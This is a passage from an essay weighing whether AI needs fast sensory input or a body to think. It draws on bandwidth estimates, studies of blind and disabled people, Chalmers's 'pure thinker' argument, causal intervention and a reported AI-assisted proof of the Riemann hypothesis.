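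log₂(180/40) ≈ 2 bits

about the world. Other general properties of natural images, such as the mix of colours, also take only a few bits to describe, and they are much the same in every part of the visual field.

This answer covers only general statistics. A child also learns what a mug looks like from behind and how a ball bounces off a wall. The kitten calculation doesn't measure this kind of knowledge, which LeCun cares about most.

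### Why researchers dispute the figure

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the ten-bit estimate leaves out the unconscious control of movement. According to Xie and Alanwar, the two neuroscientists argue that this control occupies most neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But he found the estimate convincing for conscious tasks and memories.

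In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) explains how both sides can be right. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few choices a second about which face to turn, but each turn also requires the fingers to find their places, grip, push and correct small slips. The ten bits measure only the choice of turn, while the spinal cord, the muscles, the sense of touch and the cube's own mechanism handle the rest.

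A robot's developer has to supply that lower layer too. A humanoid that sends a 16-bit command to each of 30 joints 200 times a second produces 96,000 bits a second. Much of this is predictable, so the commands carry less information than that in the sense used for the typist, but the robot still has to compute and send every one on time. The ten-bit estimate therefore does little to reduce the work of building a robot. It is more relevant to AI that writes, plans or proves theorems, because it describes those activities best.

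Even for these activities, a mind may need more than ten bits a second of input. Meister points out that a driver looks from the road to the mirrors to the speedometer, and needs a different ten bits from each. The brain needs access to the whole stream to choose among them. In text, the writer has already chosen. Someone who writes "the pan is on fire" has looked at an entire kitchen and reported the part that matters. This may explain how AI could learn so much from text, which has so few bytes.

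### People who grow up with less input

If general intelligence needed fast sensory data, people born blind should be at a serious disadvantage in thinking. Xie and Alanwar cite estimates from the 1980s that put vision at ten million bits a second, touch at one million, hearing and smell at 100,000 each, and taste at 1,000. By these figures, a person without sight receives about 11% of the usual sensory data. The figures are rough, and nobody has made a modern estimate for touch as a whole, but the loss is clearly large.

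People born blind reason, study and work as other people do. They also know a good deal about how things look. They largely agree with sighted people about the shape, size and texture of animals, and differ most about colour. But they understand as well as sighted people why objects have the colours they do. They learned much of this from language, and language models trained on text recover part of the same knowledge.

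Deafblind people receive even less, about 10% of the usual total by the same estimates. Helen Keller, an often-cited example, learned language through touch and became an author. But Chalmers (2024) points out in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that Keller wasn't born deafblind and kept touch, smell, taste and the bodily senses. He knows of no human who has lacked every sense from birth, and thinks such a person would very likely never learn to think.

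Fast movement seems no more necessary than fast sensing. Children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that severely weakens the muscles, typically develop normal intelligence even if they never walk. These cases are good evidence that human thought doesn't depend on the full speed of human senses and muscles. They are weaker evidence that a mind doesn't need a body, because all these people could sense the world and affect it by touching things or asking someone else to move them.

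### Whether a mind needs senses at all

Some philosophers and researchers argue that a system without senses can't understand anything, however much text it reads. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared such a system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where definitions lead only to more words and never to the things they refer to. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument that language models can't learn meaning from the form of language alone.

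Chalmers argues that, in principle, thinking doesn't require senses. He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never had senses or mental images. It might judge that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Since this description doesn't seem contradictory, Chalmers considers such a being possible unless someone finds a hidden reason why it isn't.

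He then examines several possible reasons. One is the theory that all concepts consist partly of sensory impressions, which is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". Other theories tie thought to the body, to movement or to tools in the surroundings, but the evidence supports each of them for only some thoughts.

A pure thinker, with no senses or body, couldn't fully grasp "red", "loud" or "painful", and it could understand the physics of a bicycle without knowing how to ride one. It might have only a mathematical idea of space. If it could also exchange text with others, it could learn about particular people and substances, because the words it received would trace back to them. It could then think about water without ever having seen it, much as people think about historical figures they know only from books.

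This is an argument about what is possible, and Chalmers calls it far from conclusive. A being that we can imagine without contradiction may still be impossible to build or train. He doesn't claim that language models think, but if he is right, a lack of senses can't by itself prove that they don't. The gaps he lists are mostly in sensory experience and physical skill, so they matter much more for the coffee test than for Hassabis's test.

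### Bandwidth while learning and bandwidth in use

A system may need a lot of input while it learns and very little afterwards. In his last years, the physicist Stephen Hawking wrote by moving a cheek muscle, at a rate that fell to one or two words a minute. That is less than 0.2 bits a second by the typist calculation, yet he continued to work on physics. His example shows that high-level thought doesn't need fast output once a person has learned to think. We can't infer much from it about learning, because Hawking grew up with a healthy body.

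Computers can take in text quickly. Speech carries only about 39 bits a second because people have to say it and follow it, but a computer can read millions of pages at once. If a language model goes through LeCun's 2 × 10¹³ bytes in 100 days, it takes in about 2.3 million bytes a second. Two human eyes deliver about 2.5 million, according to the estimate based on guinea pigs. The useful part of LeCun's objection is therefore about what text contains rather than how fast it arrives.

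Once a system is in use, how fast its sensors and motors need to be depends on the task. A table-tennis robot has to react within a fraction of a second, while someone proving a theorem can wait a day for the next piece of information. A system for cognitive work would therefore need fast sensors and motors only if it had to learn through them.

### Watching and acting

LeCun's totals count what a child sees. They leave out the child's ability to change what happens next, which may matter more. Suppose that every recording of a room shows someone raising two switches, A and B, together, and a lamp coming on. In the recordings,

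P(lamp on | A up) = 1

A learner who wants to control the lamp needs a different quantity,

P(lamp on | do(A up))

which is the probability that the lamp comes on if the learner raises A and leaves B alone. This is 1 if A controls the lamp and 0 if B does, and the recordings fit both possibilities. A million more hours of the same video wouldn't help, but one flip of switch A would settle the matter and provide a single bit.

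In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein separated the two factors in an experiment with kittens. They kept pairs of kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day in a carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around in a small basket, so both saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to put out their paws as a surface approached and to avoid a visible drop. The carried kittens didn't, although they caught up after about two days of moving freely. The same amount of visual data had very different effects, depending on whether the kitten controlled it. But the experiment tested movements guided by sight, so it doesn't show that abstract thought also depends on acting.

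Acting doesn't always require a body. An AI agent that writes a program can run it, read the error message, change one line and run it again. Changing the line and rerunning the program is an intervention in the same sense as flipping a switch, and it needs very little bandwidth. An agent can therefore learn about cause and effect in software this way, but not about how physical objects behave, such as how a towel folds.

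### What AI has done without a body

The clearest evidence of what such systems can do comes from mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean community certified the proof as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

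The proof also shows how little we can learn from the number of bytes. The first version was 17 million lines long, and a later version proved the same result in 76,000 lines. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

In the 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun said that language models could reason only in a very primitive way, if at all, and certainly couldn't plan. That is no longer true in mathematics. Claude helped prove one of the field's most famous conjectures without a body or a continuous stream of sensing and acting. It isn't a pure test of learning from text, though, because it also works with images.

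Defenders of embodiment can reply that Claude learned from text written by people with bodies. Mathematicians draw diagrams and talk about limits that sequences "approach", and their intuitions about number and space may come from handling objects. On this view, Claude depends on the physical experience of the people who wrote the text. That is probably true, and it suggests that intelligence might never have arisen in a world without bodies. But a developer building the next system can use the same text. The system needs its own body only to learn things that people haven't written down or recorded.

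A second reply is that proofs suit AI unusually well because a computer can check them. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan wrote in November 2026 of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) that two models failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but didn't fully solve the task.

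These results show that AI hasn't yet matched people across all cognitive tasks, but not that a lack of sensors is the reason. The work in Epoch AI's test took place entirely on computers, and a faster camera wouldn't have helped a model choose a better experiment. A simpler explanation is that open-ended work is hard to score, and training depends on telling good attempts from bad ones. However, human researchers may owe some of their judgment to years of acting in the physical world.

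A direct test would train two models in the same way, except that only one would get extensive experience of sensing and acting, and then compare them on tasks that involve neither. The closest published comparison is an old one, cited by Chalmers, of GPT-4 with and without image input. The two versions got equal or very similar scores on most standardized exams, such as those for law school. However, the comparison added images but not action, and the exams used the kind of questions that text prepares a model for. The result does not support the claim that richer input makes AI better at thinking, but the comparison is too limited to refute it.

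### A fast stream without a robot

Even if general intelligence needs a rich stream of sensory data, that data doesn't have to come from a physical robot. LeCun himself said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that intelligence must be grounded in some environment, but added, "It doesn't need to be physical reality. It could be simulated".

High bandwidth is easy to produce. Uncompressed video from one modest camera runs at 221 million bits a second, slightly more than the maximum for both human optic nerves combined. A four-year-old has seen about 16,000 hours of images. With enough processors to render the images, a hundred simulated robots running in real time would match that total in 160 hours, or less than a week. One real robot running day and night would need almost two years.

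Recorded video is also plentiful. Goldberg's 35,000 years of YouTube equal the waking hours of roughly 19,000 four-year-olds. Developers already have enough hours of video, but a recording doesn't respond to what the learner does. In a simulated room, a policy can raise switch A alone, see what happens, reset the room and try B. It can do this in thousands of rooms at once, and its simulated motors can run faster than any real ones.

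The bandwidth argument favours simulators over physical robots. If AI lacks only a fast stream of sensing and acting, graphics processors running a simulator can supply it faster and at lower cost than a real robot can. A simulator can't supply facts that nobody has put into it, such as which switch works the lamp in a particular house. A person or robot has to flip the real switch to find out, but this doesn't require a fast sensor or motor.
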